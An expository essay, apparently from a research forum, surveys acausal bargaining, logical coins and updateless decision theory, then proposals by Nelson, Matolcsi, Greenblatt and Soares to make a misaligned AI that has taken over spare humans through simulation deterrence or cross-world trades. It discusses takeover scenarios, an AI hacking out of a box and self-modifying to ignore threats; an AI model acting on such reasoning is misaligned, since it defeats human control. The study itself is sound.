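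Yudkowsky proposes a way round this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. You accept less than you think is fair only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair. Each side lists outcomes, starting with its ideal and getting gradually worse for both, and there is no deal if the lists have no outcome in common. In the example with 40% and 35%, the AIs could settle on about 34% for humans and 59% for paperclips, leaving 7% of the universe unused. Humans would get 0.58 and paperclips 0.59, which is less than either AI considers fair for either side but more than they would get without a deal. Because both sides lose something when they disagree, neither gains by exaggerating. The post *Cooperative Oracles* develops the idea formally, giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

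One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested wasting less by giving each side what the *other* thinks is fair for it. Humans would get 35% and paperclips 60%, with 5% unused. Neither AI could increase its own side's share by changing its idea of fairness, since that would only change the other side's share. But another commenter objected that an AI would then lose nothing by being as mean as possible, and could threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version wastes a little more so that an AI loses something by being mean.

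### A counterpart that reasons differently

Alice's two AIs use the same decision procedure, but a different counterpart might update on the result of the toss. Such an AI would take everything after tails, whether it followed CDT or EDT, unless it had some further reason to share. Under Slepnev's rule, the friendly AI would find no proof that the two would act alike, so it would take everything, and humans would expect 0.50, the same as with no deal. If the friendly AI shared unconditionally, humans would expect only 0.32.

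The proof depends only on what the counterpart would do, whatever decision theory led to that behavior. A designer who follows CDT could lock Slepnev's rule into an AI before the toss, and a friendly AI that could read its code would treat that AI like any other partner.

Suppose the friendly AI can't tell which kind of counterpart it would have had. It gives probability *c* to one that would share exactly when it does, and 1 − *c* to one that would always take everything. The link is then *c*, so the friendly AI needs to be more than 58% confident that its counterpart is the first kind. The paperclip maximiser would need to be more than 67% confident about the friendly AI. An AI that knew only that some other laboratory might have built its rival would struggle to justify that much confidence, especially since theorists disagree about which decision theory is right.

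## What if the deciding fact was mathematical and not a coin toss?

An agent that hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi can be as unsure whether it is odd or even as it would be about a coin toss, even though the digit could not have been different. The digit's parity can therefore replace the toss, and a fact used this way is called a logical coin. Nesov considered one in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, and in March 2012 Wei Dai used one to decide which of two agents with different goals has control, in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*.

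In Dai's story, a paperclip maximiser wakes up in control of the universe. Omega says she calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, and the maximiser confirms this with its own calculator. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staple maximiser in charge of a different universe. Each universe is far better suited to making the product that the agent in charge doesn't want.

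| Digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd** | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| **Even** | Staple maximiser | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

A staple maximiser arrives and asks for control. It argues that, before either of them knew the digit, the two would have agreed to swap.

A paperclip maximiser that gives odd and even equal chances expects ½ × 10^10 paperclips from keeping control and ½ × 10^20 from swapping, which is ten billion times as many. The staple maximiser's figures are the same in staples. Both agents gain from this deal even without diminishing returns. The link between their choices can also be extremely weak, since handing over control is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the other would have done so by more than one in ten billion.

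But the paperclip maximiser knows that the digit is odd, so handing over control would leave it with no paperclips. Agents that follow CDT or EDT would refuse, as they did with Alice's coin. It's less clear what a UDT agent would do. UDT ignores the result of a coin toss because the result is an observation, but an agent can work out a digit of pi without observing anything. If the agent calculates the digit before it ranks its policies, its prior gives "even" a probability of zero, so it keeps control. If it ranks the policies first, it hands over control.

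Dai saw a problem with either answer. If the paperclip maximiser should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, should it also honour deals it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? If it should refuse, does that mean it should have turned down the swap even before it knew the digit?

### Nesov changes his mind

Nesov first argued in the comments for keeping everything. On his account, UDT agents coordinate in the present rather than carrying out past commitments. They set aside any knowledge they don't share and use the rest to choose one strategy. After a coin toss, the agent that saw heads and the agent that saw tails have to set aside the result. But a digit of pi is the same for everyone who calculates it, so both players can use it. They then give no weight to the even world when choosing their strategy, so the staple maximiser has nothing to offer.

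Dai replied with a case in which Omega explains the game before you can calculate the digit, and lets you replace yourself with an AI that will hand over control later. Replacing yourself gives you an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10. Dai asked what decision theory would turn that down.

Nesov admitted he was confused. Two agents that don't know which of them has won face a prisoner's dilemma, and they do better if both would cooperate. Once they know, the winner has no reason to cooperate, so learning the digit lowers what they can expect whichever way it turns out. Nesov thought there ought to be some way for them to still get the larger prize. He imagined four agents coordinating after they had all disregarded the digit: the real winner and loser, and an impossible pair for whom the digit is even. Then he changed his mind. Only a loser could ever receive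 the 10^20, and a winner that knows it has won will not hand it over, so perhaps losing the prize was not puzzling. In a later edit to the same comment, he said he had changed his mind back.

### Slepnev's successor

Slepnev used counterfactual mugging to argue for cooperating. Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it were even. An AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when Omega asks. This is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it's odd. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, that is a good bet, so an AI willing to bet on digits of pi will write a successor that pays.

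If an AI following a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, it should also pay when it has calculated the digit itself. A week later, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev called this conclusion "pretty startling". The AI would have to keep paying even when the result looked as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

Nesov objected that the AI could tell its successor to calculate the digit and act on the answer, just as it could tell it to act on any later observation. But another commenter pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so a successor that is asked already knows the digit is odd and can only pay or refuse. Slepnev at first thought the objection defeated the argument, then decided it didn't. The case still raised a new problem for UDT, because an agent that learns the digit is odd also learns that it could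 never have been even, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

Slepnev's argument is convincing about what kind of agent to build when you don't yet know the answer. As with an ordinary coin, it doesn't show that an agent that already knows the answer should pay, unless you accept the premise about commitments. Slepnev also allowed that the argument might only show that it's strange to use probabilities to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

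### The same digit everywhere

If many distant Alices in a large universe each toss a coin, some of them start the other AI, which gives an EDT agent a reason to share. If they all use the same logical coin instead, such as the millionth digit of pi, they all start the same AI. The agent then has no real counterparts to cooperate with, however large the universe is.

The counterparts exist again if different Alices use different digits. One commenter on Dai's post argued that the right choice depends on how Omega chose the digit. If Omega used a quantum coin to decide which digit to check, the paperclip maximiser should cooperate. If Omega searched for an odd digit, the maximiser has to consider why Omega wanted one. Another commenter thought that agents should cooperate as a general policy, because about half of all logical coins fall each way. Someone replied that this means cooperating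 with players of other games, and that an agent that always takes all the resources does get all of them in each particular game.

### How much mathematics should an agent ignore?

To compare policies, the paperclip maximiser has to consider what would happen if the digit were even. But the digit is odd, so supposing it's even leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. It follows both that the staple maximiser would hand over control and that it would keep it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in such a case and how that would affect other statements, though they weren't sure these questions are meaningful. Omega has the same difficulty, because she has to predict what an agent would do after correctly calculating a digit other than the actual one.

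Even if we could make sense of impossible outcomes, we would still need to know how likely they were "before" the agent did the mathematics, and that depends on how much mathematics it had already done. In *two types of updatelessness*, Abram Demski gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. To put figures on it, suppose the number has 100 digits. Omega asks for $1 if it isn't prime, and would have given you $100 if it were. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a policy of paying loses 56 cents on average. But a quick check shows that this number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 1 in 61, and now paying gains 65 cents on average. Then you run a full test and find that the number isn't prime, so paying costs you $1.

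It is unclear which of these three states of knowledge is the prior. Demski sees no clear line between an agent that ignores too much of what it knows and one that ignores too little.

### A prior over theories that may be inconsistent

Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2013. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* credits most of the resulting ideas to Slepnev and Paul Christiano. They wanted an AI that would pay in a mugging over a digit of pi, but would calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet. To do this, the AI would inherit a "logical prior" from its creators, who couldn't calculate the digit. This prior would give some probability to inconsistent theories, as long as the creators didn't know they were inconsistent.

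For example, one theory could consist of the usual axioms of arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and a second could have the same axioms plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of the two contradicts itself, but nobody can show which without a long calculation.

Their first attempt built up theories one axiom at a time and checked only for short proofs of a contradiction. It could get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation might both lead to such a proof. The second attempt scored theories by how many consistency tests they passed, and counted "if A, then B" as true when the best theory containing both scored as well as the best theory containing A. By this standard, the axioms of arithmetic implied both that they were consistent and that they weren't.

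The third attempt was based on a hypothetical process that generates proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and throws away the invalid ones. Among the remaining proofs that start from "the AI does *a*" and end with a statement about its utility, the share that end with utility *u* is the probability that doing *a* leads to *u*. This works even in a theory that contradicts itself. Such a theory can prove any utility, but the absurd proofs have to go through the contradiction, which makes them longer, so they have little influence if long proofs are rare enough. The AI calculates these probabilities in each theory and weights them by its prior over the theories.

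An AI that used these probabilities to choose its actions directly would treat a plain bet on the digit as a gamble, even though it could work out the answer. Slepnev fixed this with an earlier idea of Dai's, in which the AI chooses a *program* to run and then does whatever the program outputs. Suppose the plain bet pays $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and costs $100 for getting it wrong.

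| Offer | Program | In the "odd" theory | In the "even" theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain bet** | Say "odd" | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| **Plain bet** | Calculate the digit and name its parity | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| **Mugging** | Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| **Mugging** | Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The AI can see, without knowing the digit, that calculating it wins the plain bet in both theories. In the mugging, calculating doesn't help, because Omega asks for payment only when the digit is odd. So the AI calculates in the plain bet and pays in the mugging, as Slepnev wanted. With the same prior, a paperclip maximiser would hand over control in Dai's problem.

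The proposal works only if the creators choose a prior that gives some weight to "the billionth digit is even" and none to "1 + 1 = 3", so Dai's question about where to stop is still open. A related proposal, *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, failed because it treated ignorance about which logical theory is true as ignorance about the results of computations.

An agent with limited computing power faces another difficulty, which a commenter on Demski's post showed using an agent that can search only short proofs. This agent can't calculate the digit, but it also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate. For all it knows, Omega can easily prove that the digit is even, in which case she might reward everyone, including refusers. The agent does pay, but only because it fails to work out what would happen if it refused. Demski replied that an agent could guess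 from experience that a calculation is hard, much as people trust that a code is hard to break.

### Paying for a decision that ignores a fact

Nate Soares has suggested a way to think about these offers without asking what impossible worlds are like. On this view, Omega is paying you to make a decision that doesn't depend on a certain fact. You can learn the fact, as long as you don't base your decision on it. So you should use reasoning that doesn't depend on the fact to work out whether her payment is worth more to you than using the fact would be.

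In Dai's problem, the offer is far larger. If the paperclip maximiser reasons without using the digit's value, it expects ½ × 10^20 paperclips from a decision that ignores the digit and ½ × 10^10 from one that uses the digit to keep control.

Soares's approach also gives a rough answer to Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2. An agent can ignore the millionth digit of pi with little effect on its other reasoning, because hardly anything else depends on it. But almost everything depends on 1 + 1 = 2, and an agent that couldn't use it couldn't judge an offer, so Soares would turn down offers that required ignoring facts of that kind. He would also want some assurance that nobody had picked the digit to cheat him, since the offer is void if he thinks about it too hard.

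Whether you should pay also depends on how Omega makes her prediction. Suppose the digit is even, and she predicts your behaviour by imagining you with a calculator that shows "odd". If you can calculate the digit yourself, you will notice the mistake and realise that you are in her imagination, where paying costs nothing. You can then pay whenever the calculator is wrong and refuse whenever it's right, which wins the $10,000 if the digit is even and loses nothing if it's odd. *Doubts about Updatelessness* finds that an idealised reasoner called a universal inductor would behave this way. Soares agrees that this is the best response to a naive predictor. A more careful Omega would have to check whether your *reasoning* depended on the digit, and Soares concedes that he can't say exactly how to do that.

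### Logical updatelessness since 2013

Researchers now have a better account of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements, called logical induction. Levine explains that the reasoner gives each statement a price, as if it were a share, and adjusts the prices as proofs come in. No trader with limited computing power and limited risk must be able to make unlimited profits from these prices. A logical inductor can therefore have a sensible degree of confidence about a digit before calculating it.

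But UDT needs a prior, and a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this prior "terrible" because the reasoner hasn't had time to think. An agent that chose its policy that early would choose more or less at random. If it waited until its beliefs were good, it might already know the fact it was supposed to ignore.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to use information when Omega's prediction takes it into account and ignore it otherwise. They illustrate this with a biased coin. Omega lets you watch some practice tosses, then explains the terms of one more toss. On heads she'll ask you for $10, and on tails she'll give you $100 if she predicts you would have paid on heads. Suppose she predicts only what you would do after seeing those same practice tosses. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay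 if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay as you would with a fair coin. An agent that behaved this way would be harmed less by a bad prior, because it would ignore information only when it had a reason to. Demski and colleagues haven't yet managed to extend this to mathematics, partly because it's unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

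Another approach lets the agent revise its prior. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega comes back a week after the mugging and asks for money again because of the same toss. An agent with a fixed prior still assigns heads and tails equal probability, so it pays again. A fixed prior looks even worse for mathematical questions, since thinking can produce ideas that the agent had never considered. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Demski still defends UDT in *coherent care*, but counts it as a drawback that someone has to specify which mathematical truths the prior should include.

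jessicata (2026) takes a more pessimistic view in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, arguing that there are no facts about what would follow if a program had returned a different output, so FDT, which relies on such facts, is ill-defined. The argument isn't aimed at UDT or at evidential theories that use conditional probabilities. An agent using one of those theories can estimate what is likely if the digit is even, as long as it is unsure about the digit. Once it is certain that the digit is odd, it faces the familiar problem of conditioning on something with probability zero.

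### Is alignment a coin or a digit?

Dai had in mind a practical case in which two people are building an AI together but want different things from it. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of their goals, and some of the facts they don't know are logical ones. They could agree now on how much weight to give each goal, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know the facts. Or they could give the AI both goals and a bargaining rule and let it choose the weights when it knows more, but by then one of them may have nothing left to bargain with.

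The same question arises about an AI's values. Alice's coin represents the success or failure of alignment, the attempt to give an AI the values its makers intend. Success depends partly on chance, such as which laboratory finishes first. But once the training program, the data and the random numbers are fixed, computation determines the resulting AI, just as it determines a digit of pi. If the methods people had were never going to work, a paperclip maximiser might later be able to prove it. The friendly AI would then be like the staple maximiser with an even digit, and an ordinary prior from just before a coin toss wouldn't be enough to make the paperclip maximiser share. It would also have to reason from its makers' ignorance about alignment.

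Nobody chose the difficulty of alignment as a trick question, which counts in its favour on Soares's test. It's harder to say whether an AI could reason as if it didn't know how difficult alignment was. Soares suspects that a civilisation can't easily reason as if it didn't know how competent it was, because its competence is closely tied to its ability to reason at all. James Faville replies that the AI would be the one making the deal, and that its thinking needn't depend on how competent its makers were. He seems right about the makers, but a superintelligence would presumably use its knowledge of how minds acquire their values all the time, including when it predicts its counterpart. Ignoring that knowledge would be much harder than ignoring the millionth digit of pi.

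## Could such a deal lead a misaligned AI to spare humans?

If people build a friendly AI, they may eventually control far more resources than they need. They could use a few of these to reward the AIs that would have spared humanity if alignment had failed. A misaligned AI that expected this would have a selfish reason to leave humans alone. Humans would also be asking for much less than in the 40/60 deal, perhaps one planet out of everything the AI could reach.

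### A promise made in 2007

Rolf Nelson suggested a version of this in 2007 on the SL4 mailing list. Suppose that people will build a powerful AI in 2040, and that it will turn out either friendly or rogue. The rogue AI wants to work out some number to 400 decimal places, and would turn the Earth into a computer to do it. Nelson proposed publicly promising that, if the AI turned out friendly, he would later ask it to make a copy of the rogue AI, with the same goals and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it set out to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it found a harmless way to do the calculation. A real rogue AI would have read this promise on the internet, and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

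The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar argument about a human villain in 2004, as Nelson noted on his blog in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Elga's Dr. Evil can't rule out that he is a duplicate whom his enemies will torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender.

In another post on Nelson's blog, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI, but one of them would build a reward-seeking AI by mistake, and nobody knows which. They promise that a friendly AI will create a simulated copy of the reward-seeker and shut it off unless it treats people decently. Then they toss a coin to decide who builds. The reward-seeker gets 1 if it takes over and disregards people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free. If it has probability *s* of being the simulated copy, disregarding people has an expected value of 1 − *s*, while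 leaving them free is worth 0.999 whether or not it is the copy. So it leaves them free if *s* is above 0.1%.

Nelson thought such a plan would probably fail. For instance, the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its programmers might have built in the belief that its world was real. But with so much at stake, he thought even a small chance of success might be worth having. A commenter on LessWrong later pointed out that the AI could also rewrite itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind.

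Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests whether it is benevolent to humans.

### A rock marked "cooperate"

Nate Soares argued in a 2022 essay that agents following FDT, or something like it, cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He was responding to people who had suggested that such an AI would leave humanity a few stars because these agents cooperate. If an FDT agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects, because its choice has no effect on the rock's move.

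People who can't read an AI's mind are in much the same position as the rock. Suppose they have a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offer to let it out in return for half the universe. They study its code, decide there is a 50% chance that it will pay, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe sounds better than they would get from the next AI. But many AIs that would cheat look the same to them, so they would have released a cheat too. Paying would cost the AI half the universe and gain it nothing. For their choice to depend on the AI's, they would have to understand its mind in detail, and Soares thinks that people who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead. (He also expects the AI to hack its way past them long before any bargaining starts.)

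Soares also objected to rewarding the AI in simulations. Suppose the AI hands over half the universe, and humans use part of that half to give its simulated copies resources worth 1% of the universe. The AI ends up with 51% of the universe in paperclips, when it could have had 100%. The reward therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a world where humans won without the AI's help.

### Trades and threats

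Soares also distinguishes trades from threats. In his sense, you threaten an agent if you commit to harming it, at some loss to yourself, in order to change what it does. He expects FDT agents to ignore threats, as they would ignore blackmail. A trade offers the agent something it wants. As a rough test, an offer is a threat if the agent would rather you had never thought of it.

The same simulation can be a trade for one AI and a threat to another. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing if humans who have already won simulate it and offer it a few planets, since they would otherwise have made no paperclips. But an AI that cares about the average reward across all its copies would prefer that nobody had made Nelson's promise, which would create extra copies and cut off their reward if they misbehaved. An AI that follows CDT might give in anyway, but Soares thinks a more sensible one would refuse.

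### One planet spared, ten paid

David Matolcsi set out a version in 2024, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that was meant to avoid Soares's objections. It works like this:

1. Humans succeed at alignment and spread through much of the universe. With the help of friendly superintelligences, they simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world.
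2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the humans outside watch what it does.
3. The AI passes if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leaves people alone. It must also rewrite itself so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
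4. If the AI passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. If it passes the test, people on Earth survive, and the AI can still have the rest of the universe.

Matolcsi proposed reducing the ten-planet reward according to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but still giving it two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind could earn it another ten. The AI would only have to predict what would earn it approval, much as it did in training. It wouldn't need the complete theory of human values that Soares had thought any such bargain would require.

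This also deals with the problem of the rock. The people who reward the AI don't have to work out what it is thinking, because they can see what it does. And the AI loses nothing by being simulated, at least if it wants paperclips.

Let *q* be the paperclip maximiser's probability that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it is not, so it accepts the deal if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that the simulators would give it the ten planets, *q* would have to be above 1/6, or about 17%.

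The AI's chance of being in a simulation depends on how often humans succeed at alignment and how many simulations they run. Suppose alignment succeeds in a fraction *p* of worlds, and each successful world runs *n* simulations. The ratio of simulated to real takeovers is then *pn* to 1 − *p*, and the AI accepts if 10*pn* > 1 − *p*. One simulation per successful world is just enough if *p* is 10%, but ten are needed if *p* is 1%.

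Only the total number of planets given to the AI, 10*n*, matters in this formula. A hundred thousand simulations that give it ten planets each are worth the same to the AI as one that gives it a million. Soares concluded that the simulations are unnecessary, and that the proposal is really a trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. Matolcsi agreed for the case of an AI that maximises expected utility and follows UDT. He still wanted many simulations, because a young AI might reason less rigorously and be swayed by the thought that it was probably in one.

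Earth may also be the smaller part of what the AI loses by sparing humans. Protecting people while it builds its first factories may delay its spread through space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year's delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Competition from expanding aliens could raise that yearly loss to one part in 100 million. The successful worlds have to give the AI more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times whatever it loses by sparing humans.

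| Share of worlds where alignment succeeds | Minimum payment if the AI's cost is one planet | Minimum payment if its cost is one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1 planet | One part in 100 million |
| **10%** | 9 planets | 9 parts in 100 million |
| **1%** | 99 planets | About one part in a million |
| **One in 100 million** | About 100 million planets | Everything they have |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, guessed in the comments under Matolcsi's post that about one ten-millionth of all resources would be enough. That fits the second row of the table. He thought changing how the AI took over would require much more than changing what it did once it was firmly in control.

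### Seventy-five coincidences

Whether humans can offer enough to make the deal work therefore depends on how often they succeed. Soares counts successes using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches that are all real. He thinks that people who put humanity's chances at, say, 20% are tempted to assume wrongly that humans succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today. The 20% may just reflect our uncertainty about whether our civilisation is up to the task. If it isn't, humans could fail in nearly all of those branches.

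Soares illustrated this with a civilisation that succeeds only if 75 even-odds quantum events all go its way, which happens in one branch out of 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22. A paperclip maximiser with linear returns would want more than that many stars from each successful branch in return for sparing one star in each failed branch. Soares reckoned that the survivors would have to give up their whole universe for a single star. He later stressed that 75 was the point at which survivors could no longer offer enough for even one star, and wasn't meant as an estimate of how doomed humanity is.

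Matolcsi found such odds hard to believe. For example, chance affects whether there is a war over Taiwan, which might stop chip production. Greenblatt argued that Soares's career choice implied better odds. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the probability of a takeover by one in 10 billion. A tiny random event decades ago could have led to a different child being born. So chance events over one lifetime must be able to change the outcome in at least about one branch in 10 billion, which is trillions of times more than one in 2^75. Even one extra week of work in the past decade, because the weather happened to spare him an illness, would lower the probability by about one in 10 trillion.

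Soares agreed that 50 years of chance events could very likely produce a civilisation that succeeds, since they would change who was born. His best guess was that saving a doomed Earth starting from 2024 would take more than 75 coincidences, but he hadn't thought about it in detail. He was more confident that almost no branch survives if it splits off when people can already hear the AI's factories approaching.

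Greenblatt's argument works well against the most extreme odds, but it doesn't show that humans could offer enough to make the deal work. At one success in 10 billion, they could easily compensate an AI for leaving them a planet, but not for a year's delay, even if they gave up everything. Greenblatt acknowledged that such odds would make trade difficult. But his figure is only a lower bound, and the true share of successes could be far higher.

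The branches that split from ours most recently contain people who remember us and would want to save us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of those branches are doomed too. Branches that split off generations ago are more likely to survive, but the people in them have a vast number of lost populations to care about. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of saved worlds to failed ones matters. He also saw no reason to start from the present, because any civilisation similar enough to ours might have the same idea.

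### Which AIs should the survivors pay?

Humans who succeeded at alignment wouldn't know what goals the AI had in a world where alignment failed. It might have made paperclips or, in Soares's example, giant gold obelisks. One commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are far too many possible AIs for humans to compensate them all.

Matolcsi answered that each successful world could pick which goals to reward at random, in proportion to how often misaligned AIs have them, so no single world would have to reward them all. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common goals, and humans succeed in half of all worlds. An AI that wants gold obelisks takes over in one of every 1,000 failed worlds and gives up a planet there. It gets ten planets in one of every 1,000 successful worlds. On average, it still gets ten planets for each one it gives up, just as it would if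 every misaligned AI wanted paperclips.

Soares doubted that the survivors could pick so accurately. He compared their task to looking at gas filling a room and working out exactly how its particles were arranged long ago, when they were all in one corner. The survivors could easily invent a plausible history, but would find it very hard to identify the true one. If most of the simulated AIs were ones that no real civilisation would build, a real AI could be confident that it wasn't simulated. Matolcsi thought that a young AI would be no better than its simulators at telling which histories were real.

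The two agreed to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would say, but Soares conceded the point before they chose the judges. He now accepted that the survivors wouldn't have to invent civilisations, because they could wait for real aliens to evolve on planets in their territory and watch them when they were about to launch a misaligned AI. Less accurate simulations could also work, provided the AI couldn't tell the difference.

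Soares thought this reduced the scheme to a simpler trade, in which humans could openly offer a star to any AI that had wiped out its makers, in exchange for a saved copy of those makers. Aliens might make the same trade for copies of us. But they might want us for reasons of their own, so Soares expected the result to be strange rather than nice, and still recommended expecting "oblivion" if alignment fails.

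Other bidders could also make the AI a better offer. An AI in another failed world might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned its last one into staples. Matolcsi replied that humans would be hard to outbid for Earth in particular, because an AI with linear returns has no reason to give more than one planet's worth of resources for a planet, while some humans would give ten for the one their families live on.

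Not all humans would want this deal. A total utilitarian, who values resources linearly because they can support more happy lives, would lose by giving up ten planets to save one when success and failure are equally likely. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, in which case even a one-for-one trade would be a loss. Matolcsi answered that people who want the deal could give up resources from their own share of the universe, and that a tiny minority might be enough.

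### Insurance for civilisations that don't know how good they are

If nearly all of the branches close to ours fail, humans could still hope for help from very different civilisations. Greenblatt proposed a kind of insurance pool. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. The inhabitants would all give a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying, so they agree that any planet that avoids a takeover will give resources to the AIs on the others in return for sparing their makers. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, which raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%.

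Soares objected that competent civilisations would have no reason to join, just as people don't share a health insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, though they might give him charity. Greenblatt replied that people can join the pool at age ten, before any of them has started smoking. Similarly, if each planet could find out by thinking a little harder that it was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, they would all do better to agree before doing that thinking.

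In 2024, Greenblatt put the probability of an AI takeover at about 35%, and understood Soares's figure to be about 85%. Greenblatt argued that the pool should work even on Soares's view, because it needs only about one in 1,000 of the civilisations that look as competent as ours to survive. He thought that was likely even if alignment turned out to be hard.

In Soares's example, members of the pool spend a millionth of their resources on it, only one in 1,000 survives, and the AIs want another 1,000 times as much to cover the overhead and risks of such a distant trade. Each failed civilisation would still get about a trillionth of its universe. His main worry was that the failures might be very strongly correlated. If alignment is too hard for any civilisation like ours, all the members fail and nobody is left to provide the resources. With perfect correlation, Greenblatt's three planets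 would each be back to a 50% chance of survival.

A 2025 forum post asked whether civilisations should therefore randomise their approaches, if one survivor could rescue the others. Randomising would help if they could make their approaches differ in ways that affect survival, but not if they were choosing between methods that all fail.

By the end of his exchange with Soares, Greenblatt considered insurance less likely to save humans than plain kindness from the AI or from aliens. He gave it perhaps a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's. James Faville, who defended trade with agents that never exist, guessed that some insurance trade would largely save humanity in 30% of the cases where alignment failed and nothing that took fewer resources had saved it.

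### Who has to reason updatelessly?

In Matolcsi's version, the AI doesn't need to be updateless. If it follows CDT and thinks it may be in a simulation, it can spare people because doing so would cause the simulators to give it ten planets. This reason lasts only while the AI is uncertain. An AI that has already spread across several galaxies will probably conclude that nobody would simulate so much, so it has to rewrite itself early. If humans only predict the AI and never simulate it, or if it is sure that its world is real, the deal gives it a reason to spare people only if it is updateless, or if it believes that the successful worlds exist somewhere and cares what happens in them.

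The successful humans need a better reason to keep the deal than the AI does, because they have already won, like the friendly AI after heads. If they followed CDT and cared only about results, they would never run the simulations, and an AI that expected this wouldn't worry about being in one. So the simulations mainly move the need for updateless reasoning from the AI to the humans. The humans could do without it if they followed EDT and believed that failed civilisations really exist elsewhere, or if they felt bound by a promise to run the simulations. The insurance pool also requires its members to set aside what they have learned about their own competence, which Soares thinks is much harder than setting aside knowledge of a digit of pi.

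Matolcsi wanted to make such a promise. He feared that a million years after a happy outcome he would no longer see the point of giving up ten good planets. Wei Dai doubted that people can bind their future selves in this way, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money as an adult on comic books. Matolcsi thought the adult might well keep the vow if it cost only one part in 100 million of his money. Dai replied that this would be a bigger sacrifice than it sounds, because money has diminishing returns for us now, but people who had met all their practical needs might value every further star equally. Dai also said he no longer fully endorsed UDT, although he knew of no better theory.

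Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against firm commitments, because acausal trade could have dangers that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi said only that he would support the plan if no serious new objection appeared.

An AI that spared humans only because it followed CDT and thought it might be in a simulation would be an unreliable partner. Anyone with enough computers could simulate it and ask for something else, so humans would have to hope that theirs was the first offer it considered. The AI might also dismiss the whole argument, which Matolcsi counted among the more serious risks because an AI can be good at seizing power without taking hypothetical simulators seriously.

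Even if the deal worked, it would save much less than most people hope for, because the AI would still take everything beyond Earth. It might also kill a great many people during the takeover, because winning would be worth far more to it than the planets it would forfeit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described such arguments as a multiplier on whatever success humans have at alignment, since only worlds where alignment succeeds can compensate AIs in worlds where it fails. He didn't think the arguments changed what anyone should do now. Matolcsi largely agreed, but thought they were a strong reason to stop telling people that a misaligned AI would be more than 80% likely to kill literally everyone.

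In 2025 Matolcsi said he would write many things differently but mostly stood by the proposal. He now imagined the trade starting among the branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT, where the winners could most easily guess what the others wanted. These winners could then look for partners in more distant branches, and perhaps eventually in worlds with different logical facts, though he doubted anyone could work out what the beings there would want.

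## Do present AI systems cooperate on these grounds, and should they be built to?

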